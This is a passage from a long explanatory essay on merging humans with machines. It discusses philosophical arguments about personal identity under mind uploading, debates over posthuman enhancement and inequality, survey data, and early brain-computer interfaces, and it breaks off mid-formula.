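Surgeons cannot divide a person this way, but software is easy to copy. Weir replaces the two half-brains with two computers that each receive a copy of your mind, and the puzzle stays the same. A merged person whose mind was mostly software could face this puzzle whenever somebody ran a backup of it.

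### Moravec's operation and Kurzweil's doubt

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec presented moving a mind into a computer as something a person could survive. In his scenario, a robot surgeon opens the skull of an awake patient, scans the top layer of brain cells and writes a program that simulates them. The patient can press a button that temporarily replaces the real cells with the simulation, and he tests it until he is satisfied that he can't tell the difference. The surgeon then makes the replacement permanent, removes the idle cells and starts on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon disconnects the old body, which dies, and connects the mind to a new one.

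Like the switch in Chalmers's thought experiment, the button cannot settle whether the patient is still the same person, because he would report no change even if a stranger with his memories were taking over layer by layer.

Moravec defended the outcome with the pattern view of identity. He argued that a person is the process going on in a head and body, that the rest is "mere jelly," and that if the process continues somewhere else, so does the person.

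Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, an anniversary selection of his essays, bases his argument for the pattern view on the turnover of matter. He writes that even long-lived cells such as neurons replace their molecules within weeks, so he cannot be a particular collection of particles. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. He exaggerates the turnover, since the DNA in most neurons lasts a lifetime, but most of the brain's matter is replaced.

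Kurzweil then argues against himself. A good enough scan could produce a copy of him while he slept. If someone told him in the morning that the copy was running well and nobody needed his old body any more, he writes, "I may beg to differ." He might not know that the copy existed, so it can't be him. If so, copying him and destroying the original would be the end of him. He thinks gradual replacement would have the same result, because it also leaves a new Kurzweil and no old one. But his body naturally replaces its matter all the time, so he asks whether he is constantly giving way to someone who merely seems a lot like him. He does not answer the question.

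The weakest step in Kurzweil's argument is the claim that gradual replacement comes to the same thing. Two processes can produce the same arrangement of parts but differ in what survives. A cathedral that masons repair stone by stone over centuries is still the old cathedral, but if they demolish it and rebuild it from the plans, the new one is a replica, even if no visitor could tell. People may not be like cathedrals in this respect, but Kurzweil gives no reason to think that only the final arrangement matters.

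### Objections to the pattern view

In *Future Minds* (2008), the American philosopher Susan Schneider asked which enhancements a person could survive if the pattern view were true. She began with a puzzle that Thomas Reid published in 1785. A young officer remembers being flogged as a boy. Years later, as a general, he remembers being an officer but not the flogging. If shared memories make someone the same person, then the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the boy is not the general, which is a contradiction.

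Defenders usually reply that a chain of overlapping memories is enough, so the boy is the general. Schneider considers a similar fix, in which a person survives changes that resemble the brain's natural ones. This still leaves the merger in doubt, because a brain does not naturally acquire a chip for working memory or a bat's echolocation. She thinks that erasing someone's childhood would clearly break the pattern, and that having nanobots maintain ageing cells would not. Most of the enhancements that lead to superintelligence fall between these two cases, and the pattern view provides no rule for them.

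Copies are a harder problem. An excerpt in Nautilus from Schneider's book *Artificial You* (2019) discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. The scan works perfectly, but Jake climbs out of the scanner still ill and realises that the android is somebody else. Both have his pattern, so having the pattern cannot be enough to be Jake. Schneider suggests adding a requirement that a person follow an unbroken path through space and time, which only the man who leaves the scanner meets. Under this requirement, no upload that works by scanning and copying would preserve the original person.

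In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* (2017), Eric Olson imagines two societies that each own a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The Austrian society wants to bring him back to attract visitors. The British one wants to question a replica, because its members feel the original has suffered enough for philosophy. Both societies would have to do the same thing with the scan. If this procedure brings Wittgenstein back, nobody could ever make a mere replica of him.

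Some defenders accept this. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* treats personal identity as an abstract type, so that a person relates to a brain roughly as a novel relates to a printed volume. Two computers could both be running you, just as two volumes can both be *Moby-Dick*. Olson agrees that this view would remove the contradiction about copies, but he finds it impossible to take seriously because an abstract pattern never changes, while people fall asleep and wake up.

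A more cautious defender could say that a person is one particular running instance of a pattern, which fits what people are like much better. But BioJake and the android would then be two instances, and a match between them does not explain how Jake could move from one to the other.

Olson thinks uploading fails for a simpler reason. We are material things, either organisms or brains, and a material thing can change all its parts over time but not all at once. You can't send a dog by telegraph, however detailed the message, because the dog stays behind whether or not the scan kills it. He accepts that gradual replacement would largely avoid the problems with copies, which is why the debate has concentrated on it.

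### Dave in two places

Chalmers gives one argument that a person would not survive being uploaded and one that they would. In the first, a scanner copies Dave's mind into a computer without harming him. Chalmers calls the one with the original brain and body BioDave and the one running on the computer DigiDave.

1. When BioDave is still alive, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the original brain survives, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it.
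3. So Dave does not survive a scan that destroys his brain.

The first premise fits how people would probably behave. BioDave would keep Dave's possessions and friends, and DigiDave would seem like a newcomer. The second premise is plausible because it is hard to see how destroying a brain could turn somebody in another room into Dave.

A closest-continuer theorist rejects the second premise, because DigiDave has a better rival only while BioDave exists. But this makes whether DigiDave is Dave depend on what happens to somebody else. A psychological theorist who forbids branching has a worse problem, because even a painless scan would then end Dave and leave two newcomers who both remember being him. Olson points out that, under this rule, Martians might be ending his existence mid-sentence by copying his brain from a distance, and nobody would know.

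Chalmers thinks an optimist's best reply is Parfit's, that Dave stands in the relation that matters to both successors without being identical to either. This is consistent, but it gives both successors an equal claim to Dave's property.

The argument in favour starts with a slower operation:

1. Each month, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do the same job. The person at the end of each month is the person who was there at the start of it.
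2. If A is B, and B is C, then A is C.
3. So after 100 months the person with the wholly silicon brain is Dave.
4. If Dave survives the slow operation, he survives a fast one, and even one that happens all at once.
5. So Dave survives instant uploading, although it destroys his brain.

The two conclusions contradict each other, so at least one premise is false. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is reasonably confident that gradual replacement is a form of survival, and he would choose it over living on in a biological brain that was falling further and further behind.

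### One brain replaced at three speeds

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. At 1 percent a month, the surgeons replace about 330 every second for more than eight years. They would have to replace 24 million a second to finish within an hour. In the third version, every neuron changes at the same instant.

Chalmers argues that anyone who denies that a person survives the slowest kind of replacement must say which step was fatal. If a tiny change can kill, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing people without their knowing it. Weir replies that he could probably survive having 1 percent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive comparable injuries, but he would not survive with a head full of Lego. So surviving the first step doesn't guarantee surviving the last. Unlike Lego, Chalmers's circuits do the neurons' job, but Weir answers that this difference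 matters only if doing the same job preserves the person, which the argument was meant to prove.

Weir is right about the logic, but the Lego patient's death is easy to explain because his thinking stops. Dave's thinking continues throughout, so anyone who says that Dave dies needs a different explanation.

Chalmers argues that nobody could point to a break, because Dave's consciousness would flow on from one moment to the next. Joseph Corabi and Schneider objected in 2012, as Weir reports, that he assumes what he needs to show. There could be experience at every moment, with the early part belonging to Dave and the later part to somebody new. Chalmers has not shown that there is "one continuous stream" in the sense that the same person has all of it, and experience that merely never stops doesn't guarantee survival.

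They also reject Chalmers's remark that Dave's family would come to accept the result as Dave. The family would react the same way to a perfect impostor. Chalmers did not offer the family's acceptance as proof, but it is weak even as supporting evidence.

Schneider had already worked through the series of replacements in the opposite direction. She assumed that a teletransported duplicate is a replica, and argued that a brain made wholly of new parts must be one too. Since no particular percentage of new parts could mark the point where the person is replaced by a replica, she concluded that something is deeply wrong with the pattern view. But she treats the patient and the duplicate alike because both consist of new matter, even though their histories are very different.

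Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argued in 2016 that the difference in history doesn't matter. Clas Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025), reconstructs their case, which uses instant replacement as a bridge:

1. Instant replacement is no better than scanning a brain and building an identical artificial one elsewhere. The main difference is distance, and survival could hardly depend on whether the new brain is more than 93 centimetres from the old one.
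2. Gradual replacement is no better than instant replacement. The difference is speed, and survival could hardly stop at an exact number of neurons per second.
3. So gradual replacement is no better than scan-and-copy.

Wiley and Koene believe that people would survive both. A pessimist could equally use the same argument to conclude that both are fatal, as Kurzweil feared.

Weber rejects the second premise because the speed of replacement matters for ordinary objects. A car that gets a new part at each service is the same car, but if mechanics threw away every part overnight and assembled the same model from new ones, the owner would have a new car. Weber explains the difference by what he calls immanent causation, in which an object's earlier state produces its later state from within. New parts can join an object by working alongside its old ones, and then help to bring in further parts.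 If every part is replaced at once, no old parts remain for the new ones to join.

He illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. If one part is replaced per unit, three are new at any moment, so old parts contribute 97 percent of what produces the object's next state. Their share falls to 85 percent at five replacements per unit and 70 percent at ten. The table applies the same calculation to the last moment of Dave's operation, using two guesses about how long a chip takes to count as old.

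| Speed of replacement | Old parts, if chips settle in within a second | Old parts, if chips take a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a month | Almost 100% | 99.97% |
| Whole brain within an hour | 99.97% | 0% |
| All at once | 0% | 0% |

On this account, Dave survives the slow operation but not the instant one. Whether he survives the hour-long version is unclear, because Weber does not estimate how long the chip takes to settle in. It also isn't obvious why a chip that works perfectly from its first moment should need time to settle in. Weber's answer to Wiley and Koene is still good, because their argument requires speed to be irrelevant to survival in general, and hardly anyone believes that about cars and trees.

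Weber accepts that there is no exact speed at which survival stops, so in borderline cases it may be indeterminate whether Dave has survived. Most people find this impossible to believe about themselves. Weber suggests this is because they picture the future from the inside, where they either imagine having an experience or don't. He thinks this limit on imagination does not show that borderline survival is impossible.

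Other accounts set different limits on what Dave could survive. If people are essentially living brain tissue, survival depends on how much of that tissue remains, and eight years of careful surgery would kill Dave as surely as an instant swap. If people are organisms that can outlive their brains, Dave could survive all three operations, provided his body stays alive. On a purely psychological account, he survives at every speed because his memories and character continue.

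### Weir's dilemma

Weir argues that people who hope to become posthuman rely on two incompatible ideas of identity. They want the change because they expect to escape death and enjoy what follows. Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", for instance, is written to the reader from "Your Possible Future Self". If Parfit is right, that kind of self-interest makes sense only if identity is a deep further fact. But when the same people explain how anyone could survive the change, they say that a person is only a pattern, which denies that there is such a fact.

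One response is to keep the pattern view and hold that survival still matters. The philosopher Ernest Sosa defended a position like this against Parfit by imagining someone who loves cubes but has no interest in six-sided solids with square faces. On learning that cubes are such solids, this person should start to value the solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Likewise, someone who learns that survival is only continuity should start to value continuity. Weir replies that someone who prizes amethyst for a magical power to prevent drunkenness can reasonably lose interest on learning that it is ordinary violet quartz.

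Which comparison fits depends on why people value survival. The amethyst buyer wanted a power that the stone does not have. But many people who have never believed in a soul are afraid to die, so it isn't clear that the fear of death depends on that belief. Weir's argument would also apply well beyond uploading. A patient who accepts Parfit's view has only continuity to gain from a heart operation, and if that is a good enough reason to have the operation, it counts in favour of an upload too.

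Weir is more persuasive about how much a person would change. The patient wakes from heart surgery with nearly all her memories, plans and habits, but a superintelligent successor might share very few of them. Anyone who values continuity for its own sake should therefore prefer modest changes to radical ones.

Mark Johnston proposed as a compromise that identity normally matters, but that people can reasonably extend their self-concern to successors in bizarre cases such as branching. Weir replies that uploading consists of bizarre cases. David Lewis tried to avoid the problem by saying that if a person later branches, two people shared a body until the split, and both survive it. But if someone is uploaded to two computers and one is then destroyed, the person on that computer dies even though someone continuous with her earlier self lives on. Continuity therefore still doesn't guarantee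 survival, as Lewis conceded.

Weber does not discuss Weir, but his account removes part of the difficulty. It ties survival to one continuing piece of hardware, and gradually replacing a single brain does not normally produce two, so Parfit's branching argument has much less force against it. Parfit's argument from degrees still applies, because Weber's threshold has borderline cases, and it is hard to see why anything so important should depend on them.

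The other main response is to accept that identity depends on a further fact and argue that this fact would carry over to the machine. Weir finds no good reason to expect this. Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement was the best candidate, but if identity is independent of every physical and psychological fact, gradual replacement doesn't guarantee that the person survives. Bostrom has suggested that a superintelligence might work out which procedures are safe, but it would need data about souls, and nobody knows how to collect any. The same uncertainty applies to ordinary life, however, since there is no better evidence that a soul stays with a person during sleep than during gradual replacement.

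Finally, people could give up the aim of personal survival. Bostrom once wrote that we might be satisfied if some parts of ourselves flourished in a being who was no longer the same person, and the sociologist James Hughes has argued that transhumanists should do without the idea of a lasting self. This avoids the contradiction completely, but merging would then give a person a certain kind of heir instead of a longer life, a prospect Weir himself finds unsettling.

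### An intact brain with a machine part that grows

Most of these arguments are about replacing a brain, but Kurzweil's main forecast leaves the brain in place. Schneider describes a case closer to his forecast in *The Future of the Mind*. You add a chip for working memory, then years later another that connects you to the internet, and you keep adding more. She asks at what point you would stop being you. The accounts of personal identity agree fairly well while the brain is healthy, but diverge once it dies.

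| Account | Brain and machine work together | The neurons die and the machine runs on |
|---|---|---|
| You are an organism | You survive, with added equipment | You are dead |
| You are living brain tissue | You survive | You are dead |
| You are continuing mental hardware | You survive if the machine part joins gradually | You may survive, if the machine part had truly joined |
| Psychological continuity | You survive if your mind changes gradually enough | You survive if the machine carries on your memories and character |
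| Closest continuer | You survive if the combined mind is close enough to yours | You survive if the machine is close enough |
| Further fact | Probably, but nobody could check | Nobody knows |

The third row extends Weber's account of replacement to parts that a person adds. The extension is natural because trees grow by adding parts. If the machine did more than 99.9 percent of the thinking, losing the neurons would be like losing the last few original planks of a ship. But a mind in the cloud would be at risk, because data centres routinely move programs from one machine to another by copying them. If the cloud had become part of your mental hardware, each move would replace nearly all of that hardware at once, and Weber thinks people cannot survive that kind of change. A dedicated device that stayed with you for life would be safer.

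The closest-continuer account oddly implies that if somebody cut the connection between your brain and the machine, the timing would determine which one was you. Early on, your brain would hold nearly all of your mind, so you would be the person in the head. Years later, the machine might hold more of your memories and plans than your neurons did, and you would be in the data centre even though your body was still awake and talking.

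On psychological accounts, keeping the brain intact does not guarantee survival, because the threat comes from changes to the mind. Chalmers thinks that a person could survive a complete redesign if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable continuity at every stage. Infants survive growing into adults in much the same way. Parfit would ask how much of what matters remains. Direct links of memory and intention would become fewer as the machine part grew, so you would have less reason to care about your successor in 2060 than about yourself next year.

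*Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) adds a version of the psychological account in which people unify their lives by telling a coherent story about themselves. A machine that preserved every memory would help with continuity. But if it also wrote the story, the user might have a biography instead of an autobiography, and it is unclear whether that would be enough to remain the same person.

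The forum post *how humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology* proposes a test for when a person could safely leave the brain behind. Doctors would sedate the neurons while the implant kept running. If the person reported, perhaps by text message, that little had changed, doctors could let the brain die. At best this would show that the implant can think without the brain, not that the person had survived, since a copy made that morning would also pass and be just as sure that it was the original.

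The blog post *Mind uploading and continuity* discusses a related idea from the neurotechnologist Max Hodak, who thinks joining two brains might avoid the problem. The original brain could be linked to its finished copy, so that one mind might experience both before the original died. If the link did create a single mind, breaking the link would divide that mind in two, as in Parfit's division, with one half about to die.

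Turner and Schneider think experiments may eventually show whether chips support consciousness, but they cannot imagine one that would decide between theories of identity, since a person and a conscious duplicate would behave alike. They want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements disclose the dispute over identity, as drug companies disclose medical risks. They advise buyers to add machinery to healthy brain tissue but never to replace the tissue with it. They suggest biological therapies to keep the neurons alive, so anyone who followed this advice could live only as long as medicine could maintain their brain.

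## Whether becoming more than human would be good, 1973 to 2026

A person can survive a change and be worse off for it, as some people are after a brain injury or conversion to a cult. So even someone who is sure that a person who merged with a machine would be conscious, and would still be the same person, has to ask whether the new life would be better than the old one.

### Bostrom's case for posthuman capacities

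Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argued that becoming posthuman could be good. He defines a posthuman as someone with at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He considers three capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking (which includes appreciating music and humour), and enjoying life and responding well to other people. By this definition, a woman who was as fit at 170 as she had been at 30 would be posthuman, even if her brain had never been connected to a machine.

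He argues that some possible posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people alive now could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. Both claims are about what is possible. He sets aside danger, cost and the effects on society, so he could be right even if every route people actually took turned out badly.

Bostrom tries to show that people want these things by their present standards. In one survey he cites, only 27 percent said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. Later the researchers asked the same people to imagine they could live that long, but only by dieting carefully, exercising, not smoking, and avoiding alcohol and stress, and 64 percent said it would be worth it. He suspects that people try to sound reconciled to death when they answer the first kind of question, but treat the second more like a real choice. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98,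 41 percent would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health.

His case for greater intelligence is more speculative. He has noticed that gifted musicians seem at least as keen to improve as people with no ear for music, and he thinks they would still be keen if they were alone and nobody rewarded them. It would be odd if each improvement were worth having up to the present human maximum but not beyond it. He admits that the gifted may have become gifted because they cared more to begin with. The inference also has a gap, because more of something can be better up to a point and then become bad, as with heat in a bath.

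Bostrom also compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and a sea, and says that such a large country must contain something valuable. It probably does, along with terrible places, and Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched. The comparison gives a good reason to explore if the explorers can choose their direction and turn back.

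### Agar's limit

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to the present human range. He rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond that range and would include Kurzweil's merger. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, reports that Agar uses Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed, and Jeanne Calment's 122-year life as benchmarks.

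Agar mainly argues that much of what people value depends on their current abilities. A critical review of his 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his example of a chess player with a brain chip as powerful as Deep Blue, which could evaluate 200 million positions a second. The player might beat anyone but would miss slowly developing a talent, which is a large part of what makes chess worth playing. The reviewer answers that people so brilliant could find harder problems to enjoy.

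That answer doesn't work for love. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, suspects that most parents would find the prospect of soon not caring about their children as chilling as that of soon being unable to protect them. A parent cannot accept a more interesting relationship as a replacement. But Agar gives no evidence that greater intelligence would weaken attachment, and it doesn't obviously do so among present humans. Bostrom thinks most people could keep their commitments after becoming posthuman, and often keep them better. He allows for exceptions, such as a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who wants him to stay as he is.

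Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, tries to satisfy both sides. If a society adopted moderate enhancements one at a time, letting each become normal before adding the next, its descendants would eventually have abilities that look radical to us, although nobody would have changed radically. To prevent large jumps, he would give some enhancements before birth or in early childhood, and keep later ones moderate compared with the person's own starting point. He concedes that this will disappoint people who want radical enhancement for themselves. His proposal is also incompatible with Kurzweil's timetable, in which people who grew up with ordinary brains extend them a millionfold by 2045.

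### A wager against uploading

Agar has a separate argument against replacing the brain entirely. He models it on Blaise Pascal's wager that believing in God is prudent, and names it after Searle, who denied that running a program is enough for thought. You can't be certain whether Searle or Kurzweil is right, so you have to bet.

| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is conscious and is you | Searle is right: the upload is not conscious |
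|---|---|---|
| Refuse | You live, with the enhancements that leave a brain intact | You live, with the same enhancements |
| Upload and destroy the brain | You live, with far greater enhancements | You are dead |

Agar thinks uploading is irrational if there is a 20 percent chance, or even less, that Searle is right. Levy (2011) objects that a rule against doing anything that might kill you cannot guide action, because it covers too many actions, such as crossing a road. He also thinks uploading is less likely to mean death than Agar supposes.

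Agar doesn't need such a rule, but without one the wager depends on how good each outcome is. Death can be given a value of 0, and the life of someone who refuses to upload a value of 1. With an 80 percent chance of survival, uploading is then the better bet if an uploaded life is worth more than 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8). With a 99 percent chance, it only has to be worth more than 1.01. Agar agrees that uploading could be rational for someone with terminal cancer, who has little to lose.

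He therefore needs to show that the greater enhancements would be hardly better for you than the lesser ones. He points out that most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million buys most of what they want. Similarly, he expects that an enhanced biological brain would satisfy most of a person's desires, including a much longer life, fluency in foreign languages and greater skill at bridge. This is plausible, but his argument requires uploading to add very little beyond that. If an uploaded life were only twice as good as the alternative, the bet would still be worth taking with an 80 percent chance of success.

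The table leaves out two points that support Agar's argument. The first is that an upload might be conscious without being you, which for you is as bad as the bottom right-hand cell. If that risk is also 20 percent, the chance of survival falls to 64 percent and the uploaded life has to be worth more than 1.56. The second is that you could wait, since Agar expects medicine to stop ageing before anyone can upload a mind. For a person who never ages and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal accident each year, waiting fifty years adds about a 5 percent risk of death. That is a small risk if people would find out in that time whether uploads are conscious. Agar doubts that they would, since philosophers still take ancient Greek ideas about the mind seriously.

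The wager has less force against Kurzweil's main forecast. Agar counts a person as uploaded once most of their thinking happens in circuits rather than neurons, so a brain with a vast extension in the cloud would qualify. But while the neurons are healthy, the worst result of losing the wager is an ordinary conscious person with an unconscious assistant.

### Endless life

Much of the promised gain is extra time, so the value of an uploaded life depends partly on whether life stays worth living as it gets longer. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that it would not. He discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has taken an elixir and been 42 for three hundred years. Everything bores her, and she gives up the elixir and dies. Williams thought her boredom was to be expected, because if her character stays the same, everything that could happen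 to someone like her will eventually have happened. If her character keeps changing instead, the later person's life may not fulfil any hope that she has now.

Agar himself doubts that boredom is inevitable, and Blackford collects replies from others. Martha Nussbaum suggests that Williams was describing his own temperament. Richard Momeyer argues that the world is too varied to exhaust, and that repetition doesn't have to bore us because some desires, such as those for food and sex, keep returning. Both replies seem right about the next few centuries, but they don't show that a mind of fixed size could stay interested for ever.

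Vinge reached a similar dilemma in 1993. He wrote that a mind whose capacity never changed would, after a few thousand years, look more like "a repeating tape loop than a person". To live indefinitely it would have to grow, but once it had grown enough, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" Growth avoids the boredom Williams described, but it requires a change that Williams thought would defeat the hope of living for ever just as boredom would.

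In an interview with the writer Kevin Kelly, published in Wired as *Singular Visionary* (2010), Vinge said that someone who became a million times bigger would resemble his present self about as much as he now resembles the fertilised egg he came from, which was "beginning to sound like death again". When Kelly said that it sounded like birth, Vinge answered that it would still be the end of Kevin Kelly.

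Bostrom would side with Kelly. A child changes enormously in growing up, and we would pity one who could not. If people normally matured into posthumans, we would think it a misfortune to stop at the human stage. But an adult who became posthuman would be giving up many plans and friendships, whereas an egg has none to lose and a small child has few.

Even if Williams is right, his argument gives little reason to refuse a longer life. In *The Six Epochs* Kurzweil promises that people will live as long as they want, which he says is subtly different from living for ever. Elina could stop taking her elixir, and by the time she did, she had lived several times as long as anyone else does. Williams gives no reason to think that all of those years were bad. His argument would matter more to an uploaded person who could not switch herself off, or whose backups somebody else controlled.

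### Choosing to have different values

If merging changes what a person cares about, it is unclear which standards to use in deciding whether to merge. The American philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience transformative if you can know what it is like only by having it and it changes the standards by which you will judge it. Blackford quotes the resulting question of which preferences should count: "Your preferences now, or your preferences after the experience?"

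This makes Agar's wager harder to use for either side. Comparing the two rows of the table requires a value for the uploaded life, and Paul argues that you cannot imagine that life well enough to assign one. You could ask people who have already uploaded, but they would answer by their new values. According to the Notre Dame review, Agar illustrates this with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. In the film, aliens take over sleeping people, who keep their memories and are then delighted with the result, but their delight is not a reason for anyone else to join them.

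The reviewer replies that segregationists in the American South also thought civil rights advocates had lost their minds to an alien ideology. Sometimes the people with the new values are right. Bostrom relies on this when he treats people who live in a condition as better judges of it than people who don't. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, yet most people who become paraplegic find life worth living. But people also adapt to their circumstances, and may then praise a change whether or not it was good.

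Blackford thinks the puzzle is less serious than it looks, because people often make transformative choices, such as becoming parents, soldiers or doctors, and most of them want some of their values to change. They can first watch others who have made those choices, though, whereas nobody has yet been through radical enhancement. He concludes that people should approach it in smaller steps, taking stock after each. This is sensible advice for an individual, but it would be hard to follow if pausing meant falling behind everyone else.

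### Equality between unequal minds

The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that enhancement would endanger democracy, which in his view depends on citizens being roughly equal in fact. Agar quotes him asking what would happen to political rights if we could breed some people with "saddles on their backs" and others with "boots and spurs". Fukuyama was alluding to an 1826 letter in which Thomas Jefferson used the same images to deny that some people are born to rule others.

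*In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) argued that humans and posthumans could both have full dignity. Western societies once denied equal status to women, people without property and people who were not white, and later granted it. Bostrom thought these societies could grant it to posthumans too, and that laws and institutions could keep preventing one group from enslaving another.

His history shows that people can learn to respect those they once excluded. But the excluded groups had always been equal to the others in every way that mattered, and their exclusion depended on denying this, whereas Fukuyama fears a real difference in ability. Laws also work partly because no group of citizens is strong enough to ignore them. Agar thinks equal rights might last if the gap were moderate and roughly constant, but he sees little chance of a stable agreement when one side's powers grow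 exponentially while the other's stay the same.

According to the Notre Dame review, Agar also worries that radically enhanced people might have a higher moral status than ordinary humans. Most people would save a human before a cat from a burning building because they think humans have a higher moral status. By the same reasoning, it might be right to save enhanced people before us, or even to sacrifice us for their most important aims. The reviewer replies that people with better moral judgment might decide that humans have been wrong about cats. That is possible, but ordinary humans would still depend on what the enhanced people decided.

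### Who could afford it and who would own it

Vinge credits an early reader of his 1993 essay with the phrase "a rather sinister elite," which the reader used to describe the people intelligence amplification would create. Vinge saw a related danger in software that helps groups think together. He wrote that in politics such software would simply strengthen whoever made the rules.

In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, published in *The Nation* in July, Torres (2026) asks who will own the computers on which digital minds run and who will be allowed to merge. Torres answers, "The digital afterlife is not for the 99.9 percent," and cites as evidence that rich technologists live in gated communities, build bunkers and hope to settle Mars. That is some evidence that they want to live apart, but companies usually make more money by selling a product to everybody than by keeping it for their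 owners.

Kurzweil has long answered the charge of elitism by pointing to falling prices. In his 2005 book, he argued that only the rich can afford a new information technology while it works badly, and that it costs almost nothing by the time it works well. Mobile phones are his favourite example. At his 2024 rate of one doubling every sixteen months, the price of a $1 million extension would fall to $1,000 in about thirteen years.

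But the rich would keep buying computing power during those thirteen years, and someone who always spends a thousand times as much as you will always have a thousand times as much of it. This hardly matters with phones, since a billionaire's phone is little better than anyone else's. It matters more if the computing power is part of a mind that competes with yours for work or political influence. Kurzweil could reply that a thousandfold advantage in computing makes little difference to what a person can do, but then the millionfold extension he promises would be worth much less than it sounds.

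Falling prices do not resolve Torres's question about ownership. A company would presumably own the remote computers that did most of a merged person's thinking. A customer who missed a payment, or whose supplier went bankrupt, could lose more than 99 percent of her mind. She would be in a much weaker position than someone who loses a phone contract.

The first users would also take the greatest risks. According to the Notre Dame review, Agar argues that healthy, comfortable people would not volunteer for early trials of radical life extension, so companies would pay poor and desperate people to take part. The same could happen with implants for healthy brains, since the volunteers would have no illness to justify the risk.

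### People who refuse

Kurzweil and Vinge both hope that merged people will be kind to those who stay as they are. Vinge imagined that they might even let the "stay-behinds" seem to be the masters of godlike slaves. He also cited a rule he attributed to I. J. Good, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He wrote that most of his friends did not believe in the rule, since it is hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. One possible reason to follow it is that a merged person may expect to meet something more powerful one day.

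Unenhanced people could lose something even if they were treated kindly. Brennan summarises Agar's prediction that unenhanced scientists would have to accept discoveries they could not understand, and would find this deeply unsatisfying. Persuading everyone else not to merge with machines would not protect them from this, because machines with no human part could also make such discoveries.

Many people might refuse enhancement. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 US adults for *AI and Human Enhancement*, published in March 2022. It asked about computer chips implanted in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Of those surveyed, 56 percent said widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13 percent said it would be a good idea, and the rest were unsure. When asked about themselves, 20 percent said they would want such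 an implant and 78 percent said they would not. Yet 77 percent favoured implants that would help paralysed people to move.

In an earlier Pew survey of 4,726 US adults, in 2016, 32 percent wanted a brain chip that would greatly improve their mental abilities. The questions were worded differently, so the results are not good evidence that interest fell. Both polls predate Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024, and opinion may have changed since.

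The answers depend on what people imagine. In the 2021 survey, 59 percent said that a brain chip would be more acceptable if users could turn its effects on and off, and 53 percent if it did not require surgery. Kurzweil promises both features. The survey on living to 100 also suggests that people may accept a practical offer of something they reject as a distant possibility. But Pew described a device that would only make people think faster, not one that would do nearly all of their thinking, and there is no reason to expect the second to be more popular.

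### Exceeding limits as the definition of human

In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil claims that humans are the species that seeks to exceed its limits. If that is what being human means, people who merge with machines lose none of their humanity and may even fulfil it, which would remove much of this dispute.

Kurzweil's definition does answer the objection that merging is bad only because the result would not be human. Anyone who makes that objection has to explain why his use of the word is wrong and why the word matters. Blackford agrees that people have no obligation to remain human, and that it is reasonable to be dissatisfied with bodies that did not evolve for our benefit.

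A natural human drive to surpass our limits would not show that merging with machines would be good. Bostrom, who wants people to become posthuman, rejects this argument for it. He doubts that humans have such a drive, since they have often resisted inventions and persecuted inventors. Even if they do have it, he writes, that would not settle whether they should act on it, because human nature includes much that is bad. Cruelty is old and widespread, and nobody recommends it for that reason. The same reply applies to anyone who defends ageing and death as natural.

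Kurzweil's definition also has the awkward consequence that a machine that kept improving itself would have a better claim to be human than people who chose not to merge, since those people would have stopped trying to exceed their limits. Nor would the definition reassure a parent who refused an implant for fear of caring less about her children, because her successor could be human in this sense and still care less about them.

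## Attempts to connect brains to computers, 1993 to 2026

No existing device can merge a person with a machine. Surgeons have connected computers to the brains of a small number of people, nearly all of them with paralysis, but these connections carry far less information than a merger would need.

Vinge suggested in his 1993 paper that a link between a brain and a computer carrying even 100 bits per second (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question) would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. Surgeons might not need to pick the target neurons precisely, since people can learn to use a rough connection. Connecting to the optic nerve might give a million bits per second, but it would require a huge web of electrodes, placed with extreme precision, and a detailed knowledge of how vision works.

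Neuralink, the company Elon Musk co-founded, now reports that its fastest patients reach a little over 10 bits per second. That is about a tenth of the lower speed Vinge suggested, but it is already very useful to them.

### From firing neurons to commands

When a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse, which an electrode can pick up from about a tenth of a millimetre away. Most implants record from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, because it stays active when a paralysed person tries to move. The computer first asks the patient to attempt known movements while it counts the pulses at each electrode. It then learns which patterns go with which attempts. A simple decoder for a cursor adds up the evidence:

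speed to the right = w₁(r₁ − b₁) + w₂(r₂ − b₂) + …

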